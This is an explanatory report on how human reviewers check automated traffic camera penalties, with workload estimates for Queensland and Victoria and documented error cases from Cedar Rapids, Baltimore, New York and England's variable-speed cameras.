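# Human review of automated traffic penalties: where it fails and how it can be made to work

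## What does a human reviewer do between the camera and the fine?

Automated traffic enforcement uses cameras, sensors and software to detect offences and start the process that leads to a fine. Authorities now use it for speeding, red lights, bus lanes, parking, seatbelts and mobile phones. *Automated Road Traffic Enforcement* (Snow, 2017) traces its growth in Britain, where authorities issued 16,921 fixed penalty notices (fines that a driver can settle without going to court) in 1960 and 5.65 million in 1991. By 2015, cameras had captured the offence behind more than 70% of police notices and more than 90% of those for speeding.

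Cameras save money because no officer has to stand at the roadside. A camera catches far more offenders than a patrol, and a driver who expects a fine may slow down. Snow also links the growth to thinner policing, noting that the number of full-time-equivalent traffic officers fell by 23% between 2010 and 2014. Governments tend to stress safety. The Victorian Government in Australia predicted in *Mobile phone and seatbelt detection cameras* that a widespread roll-out of phone cameras would prevent 95 casualty crashes a year. But the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) concluded in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) that the department in charge did not know whether the cameras were reducing crashes.

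Governments also tell drivers that a person looks at each case before the fine goes out. The Queensland Government, in *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, says that an authorised officer will examine any image the software flags as a possible offence. New South Wales gave a similar assurance, according to a text published on the website of NRSPP, an Australian road-safety organisation. This is usually called human review, which means that a person checks an offence that a machine has detected, or a penalty that it has proposed, and has the power to stop the penalty. Pre-issue review is human review that takes place before the agency sends the notice.

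The obvious reason for the promise is accuracy, since software makes mistakes. Another is legal authority. Queensland's legislation, as the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) explains, provides for an authorised officer to rule on the offence before a notice goes out, and the person who serves the notice must reasonably believe that an offence took place. A third reason is public acceptance. Snow observes that support for cameras can fade quickly when drivers' experience falls short of the perfection they expect from a machine. Maria Tamayo-Soto, who manages parking services in Las Vegas, combined these reasons when she called human review "fundamental to legal, public and operational defensibility" in Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions*. A review that satisfies the lawyers and reassures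 the public may still do little for accuracy, because the right official can approve a fine that is wrong.

### A speeding case

Much of the checking happens before a car passes a fixed speed camera in Victoria. According to the Victorian Government's *Road safety camera testing, certification and maintenance*, once a year a testing officer certifies the unit that calculates speed, contractors test its accuracy every quarter, and the camera is sealed between visits to prevent tampering.

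If a car exceeds the limit, the camera records an image with the date, time, location and speed. Two independent units measure the speed, and if their readings don't match, the case ends before anyone sees it. According to the Victorian Government's *Speed verification*, two qualified officers then review the record separately, and both must agree that the driver committed an offence. Their assessment goes to Victoria Police, who issue the fine only if they are satisfied that an offence occurred.

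The officers can confirm that the image shows a vehicle, that the record is complete and that the two readings agree. For the speed itself they depend on the testing and the certificate, because a still photograph of a car at 78 km/h looks much like one of the same car at 58. Matching readings guard against a fault in one unit, but not against a mistake that affects both or a wrong speed limit in the camera's settings.

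A photograph that shows two cars raises a similar difficulty. The Victorian Government says in its *Frequently asked questions about road safety cameras* that the camera differentiates between lanes and that only the offending vehicle's driver gets a fine. An officer can see both cars but largely has to rely on the system to identify which one produced the reading.

The case also needs a name and address. Plate-reading software extracts the characters from a picture of the number plate, and the vehicle register links them to an owner. A reviewer can check the characters more easily than a speed reading, because the plate is visible in the photograph. If the register gives a make and colour, the reviewer can compare those too. The photograph will not show that the owner sold the car last week, and it may not show who was driving.

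### A phone-use case

No instrument measures whether a driver is holding a phone, so image-recognition software checks each picture and flags those that appear to show an offence. In Victoria, the contractor Jenoptik Australia runs both the software and the cameras, which sit on roadside trailers and photograph every passing vehicle. VAGO's audit describes the stages that follow.

| Stage | Who acts | What they work from | What they can stop |
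|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Jenoptik's software | Every image | Any image with no apparent offence |
| First check | One Jenoptik employee | The flagged image | That image |
| Session check | A Jenoptik team leader | Details of the camera session, such as whether the camera stood in the right place | Images from an invalid session |
| Verification | Two Jenoptik employees working separately; a team leader settles disagreements | The image | That image |
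| Decision | Victoria Police | The images that Jenoptik sends on | The fine |

Jenoptik hands part of the verification to a subcontractor. Its staff may reject an image that is too unclear to judge, and any image still in doubt after verification goes to the police. Jenoptik and the police meet to review these cases, and Jenoptik adjusts its procedures to match the police's decisions. The police team at the last stage also decides speeding fines, and its members can ask a supervisor about an image they are unsure of.

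For every 1,000 vehicles that the cameras photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software passed 147 images to human review, Jenoptik's reviewers passed 7 potential offences to the police, and the police issued 6 fines. Jenoptik's reviewers, who have no power to issue fines, therefore made nearly all of the human rejections. Some drivers who were not fined may still have been using a phone, because unclear images are also rejected.

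Reviewers can check a phone detection more fully than a speed reading, because they see the same picture that the software classified and can make the whole judgement again. How hard that is depends partly on the wording of the offence. According to the transport department's 2024 assessment, drivers in Queensland may not have a phone in the hand or resting on any part of the body, even if it is switched off. A reviewer there does not have to work out what the driver was doing with the phone, but must be sure that the object is a phone. Jenoptik gave VAGO's auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of an object that staff could mistake for one.

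Queensland divides the work differently, and its reviewers see different information at each stage. A privacy assessment for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads (2022) describes how the software produces a cropped, zoomed-in image from which nobody can identify the vehicle. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office, 2025) lists this cropping among the privacy protections for the first human check, at the camera company. An employee looking at this image can judge what the driver is holding but cannot check the plate. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office, the state agency that issues the fines, then review what the company sends on. The office's computer system fills in the owner's details from the number plate, and staff can verify them in the vehicle register.

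The state's public web page describes only the authorised officer at the revenue office. It omits the company's reviewers, who checked 2.7 million of the software's assessments in 2024, although the transport minister confirmed their role to parliament in his answer to *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025). South Australia is more open about the sequence. Its government's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a human adjudicator who verifies the software's finding and a trained police adjudication officer who then validates it.

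In all of these systems, reviewers routinely see only the images that the software has flagged, and Victorian regulations require any image it rejects to be deleted within 24 hours. Reviewers can spare a driver whom the software wrongly flagged, but finding the offences it missed takes a separate audit.

### Visible and hidden errors

Whether a reviewer can correct a mistake depends on what the material shows. A visible error is one that a careful reviewer could see in the image or record on the screen. In one invented example, the software flags a driver for holding a phone, but the enlarged picture shows a sandwich. In another, the plate reader returns an 8 where the photograph plainly shows a 3, and the system pulls up the wrong owner.

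A hidden error is a mistake that this material does not reveal. For example, a technician might set a camera to a limit of 60 km/h on a road where the limit is 80. The reviewer sees a sharp photograph, a reading of 76 and a recorded limit of 60, all of which are consistent. Or a thief could copy the plate of a parked car onto another car of the same model and colour. The plate is legible, and the register returns the name of the parked car's owner, who was at home.

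Looking more carefully at the picture can help a reviewer catch the sandwich error but not the speed limit error. Which errors a reviewer can catch also depends on what else the agency shows them. A photograph of the nearest speed sign would expose the technician's mistake. A passenger with a medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt looks like an offender in the picture, but Queensland's transport database holds records of exemptions, and a reviewer who finds the right record can drop the case. In Las Vegas, according to Route Fifty, the parking system gives the officer images of the vehicle, its plate and nearby signs, along with location data. Officers may also have to go to the scene and take more pictures, since the software cannot fully interpret things like temporary signs. A visit to the scene suits parking better than speeding or phone use, where the car has already gone.

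A false positive is a flag on a driver who committed no offence. It harms that driver only if it gets through every later check and becomes a wrongful penalty, meaning a penalty for someone who did not commit the offence or was not liable for it. The two rates can differ widely, so the number of false positives at the software stage is a poor guide to how many innocent people are fined. Outsiders often cannot work out either figure. In the 2025 question to Queensland's minister, a member of parliament asked for the system's false positive rate and the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The minister's reply contained neither.

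Review can also fail when every step formally takes place. Rubber-stamping means approving cases without an examination that could change the outcome. The reviewer opens the file and clicks "approve" regardless of what the picture shows. An attentive officer who approves a fine because the file contains the wrong speed limit is not rubber-stamping, but needed more accurate information. The two approvals may look identical in the agency's records.

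Batch approval is a single authorisation that covers many cases, as when an official signs off a list of 500 fines. A contractor's employees may have checked every picture beforehand, but the official with the legal power to impose the fines may have examined none of them. Where contractors screen the cases and officials impose the fines, as in Victoria and Queensland, the claim that "a person checks every case" could be true only of the contractor's staff. In both states, however, officials do review the individual cases that reach them, according to the auditors.

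### From the notice to the debt collector

Once a Queensland official has accepted a case, the system generates a notice, and a contracted mailing house prints it and posts it to the vehicle's registered operator, who may not have been driving. If the operator pays, nobody has a particular reason to look at the picture again. The operator can instead nominate another driver, usually by statutory declaration, and a separate team at the revenue office then processes the nomination and reissues the notice. The operator can also report that the car was stolen or had changed owners before the offence.

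The recipient is the first person in the process who knows more than the file contains. Some hidden errors are very unlikely to be found before the recipient is involved, and even then they are found only if the recipient notices the mistake and takes the trouble to object.

An objection can lead to an internal review, in which the issuing agency reconsiders its own decision. In Queensland, people who are fined get copies of the images and can ask for an internal review or challenge the fine in court. The revenue office that approved the notice there also handles disputes about it. Victorian drivers send their requests to Fines Victoria, which administers camera fines. The official doing the review can withdraw a penalty based on facts that earlier reviewers didn't have, such as proof that the vehicle had been sold.

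An appeal is a challenge decided by a court or tribunal outside the agency, where the agency has to defend the fine. In Victoria the police bear the cost and risk of these proceedings, which VAGO regards as an incentive to decide accurately in the first place. The incentive is weaker for types of fines that people seldom contest.

If the recipient does nothing, the fine becomes a debt to enforce. In Queensland, the State Penalties Enforcement Registry, part of the revenue office, collects these debts along with court-ordered penalties. Someone who never received or opened the letter can reach this stage without having told anyone that he no longer owned the car.

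## How many cases can a reviewer examine?

A driver who never opens the letter depends entirely on the checks made before it was sent. The care reviewers can take depends partly on volume, because a small team that must clear thousands of images a day can spend only a few seconds on each. Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras are a good example to calculate from, because the state's auditors published the number of cases at every stage.

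### Queensland's cameras in 2024

The Queensland programme covered nine portable devices and 12 fixed lanes in 2024. The table gives the Queensland Audit Office's figures for that year and percentages calculated from them.

| Stage | Cases examined | Cases passed on | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million assessments | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Camera company, human check | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 5% |
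| Revenue office, two officials | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 83% |

The camera company is Acusensus, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Its reviewers rejected about 19 of every 20 cases that reached them, nearly 2.6 million in all. Officials at the revenue office rejected about one in six of the rest, or about 23,000. The company therefore made 99% of the human rejections, much as in Victoria.

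The auditors rounded these figures, but the rounding hardly affects the rates. The company's pass rate stays at about 5%, and the revenue office's stays between 82% and 84%. The auditors also note that the software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so 208.4 million is a count of assessments, not of photographs or vehicles. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, so fewer than 83% of the cases ended in a fine that stood. The audit does not give the number of withdrawals.

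The pass rate of 5% is low partly by choice. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the large number of reviews at the company lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. Software that flags more cases misses fewer offenders but gives reviewers more work. Victoria's software flags a much larger share, sending 147 of every 1,000 vehicles to human review, against 13 of every 1,000 assessments in Queensland. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but at Victoria's rate Queensland's reviewers would have faced about 31 million images instead of 2.7 million.

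The later stages look similar in the two states. In both, contractors' staff passed on about 5% of what they saw. Officials then issued fines in roughly five out of six of those cases in Queensland and six out of seven in Victoria. These rates measure how often one group of people agreed with another. Finding out how many of the approved cases were wrong takes a separate test.

### From cases to hours

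The staff time that a review stage needs is a simple product:

hours = cases × reviewers per case × time per case

The Queensland audit gives the first two terms but not the third, so the times in the next table are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the work. The last column assumes that a full-time reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year looking at cases.

| Task | Cases | Reviewers per case | Assumed time | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
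|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at each flagged image | 2.7 million | 1 | 10 seconds | 7,500 | 5 |
| Look at each case sent to the revenue office | 137,000 | 2 | 1 minute | 4,600 | 3 |
| Inquire into each case sent to the revenue office | 137,000 | 1 | 15 minutes | 34,000 | 21 |
| Look at every assessment, with no software filter | 208.4 million | 1 | 10 seconds | 579,000 | 362 |

On these assumptions, about eight people could do all the review that Queensland promises. They would spend a little over six minutes for each fine issued, most of it on images that led to no fine. Eight are enough only because the software first discards nearly 99% of the assessments. Without that filter, the state would need hundreds of reviewers to give each assessment the same ten seconds.

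Reviewers could also spend longer on each image. If they spent 30 seconds instead of ten, the company would need about 14 full-time reviewers instead of five. The extra salaries would be a real expense for a contractor working to a fixed price, but a modest one for a programme that issues 114,000 fines a year. An agency that claims it can't afford more than a few seconds per image should be able to show its calculations.

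The workload also grows with the number of cameras. According to iTnews, Queensland signed an A$27.4 million contract extension with Acusensus in December 2024 as part of an expansion of its camera programme. If the new cameras produce flags at the same rate as the existing ones, review hours will rise in proportion. To prevent that, the software must flag a smaller share of images or reviewers must work faster.

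Some errors can't be found in the picture, however closely a reviewer looks. With fifteen minutes, an official could search for a medical exemption, compare the car with its register entry, check where the camera stood or telephone the owner. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), James Lister, who chairs one of the parliament's committees, said that when the seatbelt cameras arrived, constituents complained that a doctor's letter kept in the glovebox, which had always satisfied police at the roadside, no longer counted. They had to complete a new form before the state would recognise the exemption. His account is anecdotal, but it shows how much easier it is to learn some facts at the roadside, where a driver can simply tell the officer about an exemption, than from a photograph, which leaves an official to search for it.

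Inquiries of this length would take almost three times as many hours as both existing checks combined, even if they covered only the cases the company had already passed. Extending them to all 2.7 million flagged images would take 675,000 hours, the work of more than 400 full-time reviewers. Reviewers can therefore look at every flagged image, but inquiring into every case would take far more time.

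An agency could instead investigate some of the cases. Investigating one in 20 of those that reach Queensland's revenue office would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one person's work. Choosing the cases is difficult because a hidden error often leaves no sign in the file. A random sample would find some of these errors, but most of the affected drivers would still be fined.

Some mistakes, however, affect every case from a camera, so a single check can protect thousands of drivers. Victoria's session check already works this way. Checking each of Queensland's nine devices and 12 lanes for 15 minutes a day would take about 1,900 hours a year, a small fraction of the time needed for case-by-case inquiries. These checks could reveal a camera with the wrong location in its settings, but they would not help a driver who had recently sold the car.

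### How much time police reviewers have had

Portland, Oregon, long relied on police officers to review its camera tickets. Its fixed speed cameras issued 38,502 tickets in 2020, or 105 a day, according to Willamette Week's *Legislators Scrapped Requirement That Police Review Speeding Tickets From Fixed Cameras* (2022). Dana Dickman, who managed traffic safety for the city's transport bureau, told legislators that officers did all of the review on overtime. Each officer's share of the 105 daily tickets depended on how many officers split the shifts.

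The city's accounts allow a rough estimate of the time police spend on each case. Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Legislative Report Outcome Evaluation* gives the cost of police work on the fixed speed cameras as $191,632 for 2023 and 2024, when the courts received 54,556 cases from them. That is about $3.50 a case. Willamette Week calculated in 2022 that an officer on the starting salary would earn about $50 an hour on overtime. At that rate, $3.50 pays for a little over four minutes.

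Officers probably spent less than four minutes on the average photograph. The same money also paid for court appearances and presumably for time spent on images that officers rejected, and experienced officers cost more per hour than new ones. The figure could also be too low, because the bureau warns that expenses appear in its accounts after a delay. Four minutes is still a useful ceiling. At that pace, one officer would need about seven hours, close to a full working day, to review 105 tickets.

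The reviewer spends those minutes checking the images against the bureau's criteria, which include the clarity of the plate, glare on the windscreen, anything blocking the view of the car or driver, and whether the vehicle and the driver's gender match the records. Portland does slower checks later, and only for owners who object. An owner who wasn't driving can send the court a "certificate of innocence", and the court dismisses the citation. A police officer then compares the camera's picture with the owner's driving licence photograph. If they appear to show the same person, the police reissue the citation. If the officer is in doubt, they drop it.

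The volume has grown since. Portland's cameras of all types produced 105,352 court cases in 2023 and 2024, an average of 144 a day. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Over 30 speed & intersection cameras operating across Portland’s High Crash Network* (2026) reports more than 69,000 citations between November 2025 and early June 2026, or roughly 300 a day.

Police had expected this. When asked in December 2024 about adding more cameras, the traffic sergeant Ty Engstrom called reviewing the citations "a daunting task", according to BikePortland's *PBOT’s new ‘enforcement agents’ will take over camera citation review from police* (2024). Willamette Week's *Data Shows Automated Speed Cameras Work* (2025) reported that, the following summer, a spokesman for the transport bureau gave the availability of police as one reason the city had not installed cameras faster. He also cited procurement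 problems and the capacity of the county court, so review was only part of the delay.

### When reviewers fall behind

In Seattle, nearly 100,000 traffic tickets expired before a police officer had reviewed them, which cost the city about $4.3 million, according to KIRO 7's *Nearly 100,000 traffic tickets expire from SPD shortages*. The police blamed a shortage of staff. Between January and August 2021, 14% of tickets expired. The share was 16% in the same months of 2022 and fell to 3% in 2023.

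School-zone cameras added to the backlog when the city turned them back on. The Urbanist's *Pedestrian Projects Face Delays as School Camera Funding Falls Short* (2023) reported that an officer in the traffic enforcement division later told a school safety committee that the department hadn't been able to keep up with the tickets. The transport department's budget for pedestrian safety and safe routes to school fell $6.5 million short. The lapsed tickets do not account for the whole shortfall, because officials also pointed to disappointing revenue from new cameras and, according to Capitol Hill Seattle Blog (2023), to changes in how people drove.

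Lapsed tickets let off drivers who had broken the law, but they did not penalize anyone wrongly. This is an advantage of requiring approval before a notice goes out, because a case that reviewers don't reach in time ends without a fine. Innocent drivers are at risk when managers respond to a backlog by asking for faster approvals. The Urbanist reported that the police had resolved the problem with a new staffing plan, which suggests that they added reviewing hours rather than cutting the time spent on each case. It also doubted that the staffing would keep up with a planned doubling of the cameras.

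A heavy workload does not seem to have turned the Seattle officers' review into a formality. In the first eight months of 2021 they rejected 28% of all tickets and issued citations for 59%, so they turned down nearly a third of those they reviewed. For school-zone cameras, at least, City of Seattle's *Automated Photo Enforcement Program* says that the contractor removes events that are clearly not violations before the police see them, so the officers were rejecting tickets that had already passed one check. Without the officers' reasons, it is impossible to tell how many innocent drivers they spared.

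The backlog built up because state law allowed only police officers to review the tickets, and Seattle was struggling to recruit them. Money was not the obstacle. Each lapsed ticket cost the city about $43, while four minutes of an officer's time costs a little over $3 at the hourly rate used above for Portland. Even if Seattle paid its officers twice as much, reviewing the tickets would have cost far less than letting them expire.

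### Letting civilians do the work

Oregon and then Washington changed their laws so that trained civilians can review camera cases. Police unions opposed a bill introduced in Oregon in 2021. Their lobbyist objected that the new officials would escape the standards and accountability measures that apply to police, according to Willamette Week's *Police Unions Will Oppose Changing Law* (2021). The newspaper later pointed to overtime as a more practical motive.

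Oregon's *HB 4105*, which became law in 2022, allows a "duly authorized traffic enforcement agent" to review photographs and issue citations. To address concerns about standards, the City of Portland promised in its *FAQ for HB 4105A* that civilian reviewers would have the same training and accountability measures as the police who did the job. The company supplying the camera system would run the initial course, covering technical matters, court procedure, photography and privacy. That arrangement deserves some caution because in 2023 and 2024 the city's contractor earned a fee that varied with the number of fines and class fees that drivers paid. A company paid this way has little reason to teach reviewers to reject more cases.

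The city also argued that the practice was common. Of the 23 states with automated enforcement (including the District of Columbia), it counted 11 where some jurisdictions did not require a police officer. That count may be slightly too high, because it includes Washington State. The journalist Packer (2024) explains in *Washington's Traffic Camera Laws Get a Significant Overhaul* that state law there still required sworn officers in early 2024.

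Washington's legislature approved its own change that March, after lobbying by Seattle. The city's deputy mayor, Tim Burgess, told legislators that he would rather send officers on patrol than have them "sitting in a room looking at video all day". According to MRSC's *Automated Traffic Safety Cameras*, the law now allows three groups to issue camera notices: police officers, trained civilians employed by police agencies, and staff of local public works or transport departments who work under qualified traffic engineers. Civilians must be "sufficiently trained and certified", and police officers or traffic engineers must provide the training.

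Neither law produced new reviewers immediately. In Portland the police were still reviewing every citation in July 2025, more than three years after the bill passed, because the transport bureau had to design the programme and hire people. By June 2026 either a civilian agent or a police officer was reviewing each one. The bureau had planned for its own staff to review citations from fixed speed cameras and for the police to review those from intersection cameras and mobile vans. In Washington, Packer warned that cities might have to bargain with police unions before civilians could take over. In April 2025 Seattle was proposing to let other trained city employees review citations (Seattle Department of Transportation, 2025).

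An hour of review costs less with civilian reviewers, because they can work normal hours instead of overtime and are not needed for patrols. An agency can use the savings to spend longer on each case, or to run more cameras with the same few seconds per image. Changing who may sign the citation does not determine which it will do.

Outsiders cannot tell which has happened without knowing the time spent per case, and agencies rarely publish it. Oregon law requires Portland to report to the legislature on how it administers its fixed cameras. The city's report for 2023 and 2024 includes the cost of police work but not the minutes spent on each citation. Queensland's transport department audits the software every week to check whether its results match human assessments. Its auditors list inadequate human involvement among the risks of the camera programme, but their report does not include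 the time reviewers spent on each picture.

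## Which errors have reviewers let through in traffic enforcement?

Reviewers have let through very different kinds of error in four well-documented cases, three in American cities and one on England's motorways. The cases range from the simplest, in which an officer approved tickets for speeds that were plainly too low, to the hardest, in which police could not have detected the error from the file.

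### Cedar Rapids: speeds below the threshold

Cedar Rapids, Iowa, restarted its traffic cameras in July 2019 after a break of more than two years. Police policy was to ticket only vehicles going at least 12 mph over the limit. On Interstate 380, where the cameras issued most of their tickets, that meant 67 mph in a 55 mph zone. In August the city admitted sending 12 citations to vehicles going only 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to The Gazette's *Speed camera ticket errors force Cedar Rapids police to step up review* (2019).

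The city expected a police officer to review and certify every ticket. The officer looked at the date, time, location, vehicle, registration and speed, and could also examine photographs and video. The error was visible, because the reviewer only had to notice that the speed was too low for a ticket. Sensys Gatso, which operated the cameras, investigated and reported that the equipment had not failed. Greg Buelow, a public safety spokesman, said that a processing error had let the low-speed cases through to the police, and that an officer had then approved them. An officer caught one of the 13 known faulty tickets before it went out.

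The volume of tickets may help explain the lapse. Earlier that year the city had estimated that an approval took about a minute. In the first four days of July the cameras issued 5,074 tickets, or nearly 1,300 a day. At that pace, reviewing them would take 21 hours a day. Those days may have been unusually busy, since in 2016, the last full year before the break, the cameras averaged about 400 violations a day, or roughly seven hours of review.

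Tickets started at $75, so the 12 citations came to at least $900. The police at first apologised for a single ticket, and found the others when they looked into it. The Gazette mentions no refunds. The tickets broke the police's own policy, but they did not accuse anyone falsely, because the drivers had exceeded the speed limit.

The police and Sensys Gatso responded by adding a daily staff check for citations under 12 mph. A computer can reliably compare the speed on every ticket with a threshold, so an automatic block would be a better safeguard against this error than asking officers to concentrate harder.

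Cedar Rapids made an earlier mistake in September 2016, when it sent 4,800 notices that threatened people's credit scores, although the Iowa Attorney General's Office had already said that such threats were unlawful. Reviewing each offence would probably not have prevented this, because the error was in the wording of the letter, which an officer checking a car's speed and plate may have had no reason to read.

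### Baltimore: wrong speeds

Unlike the drivers in Cedar Rapids, Daniel Doty was accused of speeding when he had done nothing wrong. A Baltimore speed camera recorded his car at 38 mph in a 25 mph zone while it was standing still, according to The Verge Today's *Baltimore's speed trap cameras are wrong 10 percent of the time*.

In 2012, the Baltimore Sun reported that at least seven of the city's 83 radar cameras were prone to fining drivers who weren't speeding. The city put the error rate at a quarter of one percent, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014). In December 2012, the contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, told a mayoral task force that five faulty cameras had an error rate of 5.2% and that it had taken them out of use, according to *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*. The five had generated at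 least 15,000 tickets at $40 each. If the 5.2% rate applied to all of them, about 780 tickets were wrong.

The city then hired the consultants URS Corp. to check the previous year's tickets. URS estimated that more than 10% were wrong, 40 times the rate officials had claimed. The city received this result in April 2013 and refused council members' requests to release it. The public learned of it only the following January, when *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) reported data that the Sun had obtained.

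The error rate varied between cameras. WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials* reports 45% for one camera and 58% for another. A driver ticketed by the second camera was more likely to be innocent than guilty, which a network-wide average would not have shown.

Estimates of the total number of wrongful penalties are less certain. The city issued roughly 700,000 speed camera tickets in the 2012 fiscal year. Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams Says Up To 70,000 Tickets Were Issued In Error* (2014) notes that if 10% were wrong, the city wrongly issued 70,000 tickets worth $2.8 million. This assumes that the audit's error rate held across the whole network all year. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Maryland*, an article on a website that campaigns against traffic cameras, says that the auditors considered more than 36% of tickets wrong or questionable.

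The city and its contractor both disputed the findings. Mayor Stephanie Rawlings-Blake's office called the audit "inconclusive", and she said that URS was not "sufficiently qualified" to test the cameras, according to an editorial in The Washington Times (2014). Mark Talbot, a Xerox executive, told ITS International that less than 0.5% of the citations issued under the contract had problems. The auditors had less reason than the city or the contractor to play down the errors, since they had neither run the cameras nor collected the fines. Even so, their 10% figure is better treated as an estimate than as a count of innocent drivers.

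Talbot also accepted that people should have caught some of the errors. He said the contractor had not properly retrained some of those who processed citations, and that they should have noticed anomalies in the images, including incorrect speeds.

A reviewer can roughly check a car's speed from two photographs taken a known interval apart, but not from one. A car travelling at 38 mph covers about 17 metres in a second, so if it is in the same place in both photographs, the reading must be wrong. Smaller errors are harder to spot. If the camera records 38 mph for a car travelling at 33, the car moves only about two metres less in a second than the reading implies, and a reviewer would have to measure distances in the picture to find the error.

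City officials said they shut down the camera network after receiving the audit and refunded the tickets they believed were wrong. Drivers therefore depended on the city to identify the mistakes, even though it had earlier put the error rate at one-fortieth of the auditors' figure.

### New York: legally parked cars and early tickets

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts cameras on buses to detect vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. In 2024 the system issued about 3,800 mistaken tickets on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reported that more than 870 of them went to legally parked vehicles. Almost all the rest, about 3,000, went to drivers during what should have been a 60-day warning period, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who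 block bus lanes* (2025).

George Han received three tickets in one day for East 79th Street, where he knew he had parked legally. He fought them in court with little success. After he took his story to a local television station, he received a flurry of letters apologising for the tickets.

The city's transport department says that a person reviews every violation its cameras detect. The Public's Radio reports that someone is supposed to watch each bus-camera video before deciding whether to issue a ticket. The department declined to explain how its reviewers had failed to notice that hundreds of cars were legally parked.

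It also declined to say how many reviewers it had. Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras Issued Nearly 3,800 Unwarranted Citations* reports that the city's red light, speed and bus lane cameras together issued more than 40,000 violations a day. Reviewing a day's violations at ten seconds each would take 111 hours, or 14 people working eight hours. At a minute each, it would take 83 people. Both staffing figures are minimums, because reviewers must also look at the cases they reject.

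According to Motor1, many of the legally parked drivers received photographs that showed their innocence. A reviewer who knew the parking rules on that stretch of road could have seen the error in the photographs. Other reviewers would have needed to see the parking signs or check a map of the restrictions. Hayden AI, which supplied the system, said that the problem was one of configuration and had nothing to do with the AI. This distinction matters for reviewers because the software could identify a parked car correctly and still apply the wrong rule to its location.

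The early tickets involved a different mistake. A video of a car blocking a bus lane looks the same on the last day of a warning period as on the first day of enforcement. Reviewers could have caught the error only by comparing the date of the recording with the date enforcement began on that route. As in Cedar Rapids, a simple automatic check could have stopped all of these tickets.

Issuing fines early also removed a safeguard. An MTA spokesman said the warning period is normally a "shakeout phase" in which staff find and fix such glitches. A driver who receives a mistaken warning can report it without having to pay or go to court.

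The MTA cancelled the mistaken tickets and promised to refund any payments, but repeated errors can be expensive for a driver in the meantime. The City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* describes a scale of fines, in force since August 2024, that rises from $50 for a first offence to $250 for a fifth, so three tickets within a year cost $300. The programme now covers 76 bus routes, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*, so an undetected mapping error could be more costly.

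Route Fifty describes a case similar to New York's in California, where the Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District sent $110 tickets to drivers who had parked in legal spaces away from a bus stop. The district had also said that its staff reviewed the cases.

### England: cameras out of step with the signs

On some English motorways and major A roads, electronic signs change the speed limit to suit the traffic. One system controls the signs, and a separate camera system, HADECS3X, detects speeding. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, began upgrading the cameras in 2019. After the upgrade, some cameras occasionally applied a limit the sign no longer showed.

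Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* reports that the camera system needed about 17.33 seconds to register a new limit. A car travelling at 60 mph covers about 465 metres in that time. If a sign changed and then quickly changed back, the camera could keep using an outdated limit. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* gives the example of a sign showing 60 mph while the camera still applies a limit of 40. A driver doing 58 would be within the displayed limit, but the camera would record a serious offence. The delay could also let drivers escape a fine just after the limit had dropped.

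Police forces received the camera data and, according to the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, examined the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. But officers could not have found the mistake from the photograph or the speed reading, just as they could not have found a wrong limit in a camera's settings. They would have needed a reliable record of what the sign displayed when the driver passed it.

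The police wrongly issued a notice of intended prosecution, and dashcam footage from a member of the public then revealed a mismatch between the signs and the cameras. On 25 January 2025, Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerted National Highways to a possible problem with an offence on the M5. Tracy Westall, who led an independent review for the Department for Transport, wrote that the fault might have stayed undetected without the footage, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras ...* (2026).

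The response was slow. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that National Highways informed his department of the problem on the M5 only in September 2025. Ministers learned in October that the problem was national. On 17 October, nearly nine months after the first alert, the company had its supplier stop sending variable speed data to the police. At the average rate of errors since 2021, the cameras would have produced another 400 to 500 false activations in those months.

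Westall identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) is scathing about National Highways but quotes her findings directly, including limited use of data, incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale, and "voices not heard". The driver's challenge had exposed the fault, but the organisation that could correct it did not act quickly enough.

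National Highways counted about 2,650 false activations between 2021 and 2025, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras. Fewer drivers faced wrongful enforcement, because the police did not pursue every activation. Lightwood stressed that the cameras covered only 0.2% of England's roads. Ames objects that this figure understates the problem, since motorways and major A roads make up only a small part of the road network. The fault was widespread among the company's cameras, affecting 154 of 400.

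An error rate of about one in 2,300 activations is also hard to detect by sampling. If an auditor had compared 1,000 random activations with a perfect record of the signs, there would have been a 64% chance of finding no errors. The auditor would have needed a sample of about 6,800 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Comparing every activation with the sign records by computer would be much more practical. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) describes the agency's remedy as a "data check" to prevent further wrongful prosecutions.

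To correct the mistakes, the government promised to reimburse drivers, remove points from their licences and put right any wrongful prosecutions. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 21st January 2026* (2026), Lord Hendy, another transport minister, told the House of Lords that people could also send National Highways evidence of related costs, such as the costs of losing a licence. By November 2026 the government said it had offered redress to everyone it could identify and contact.

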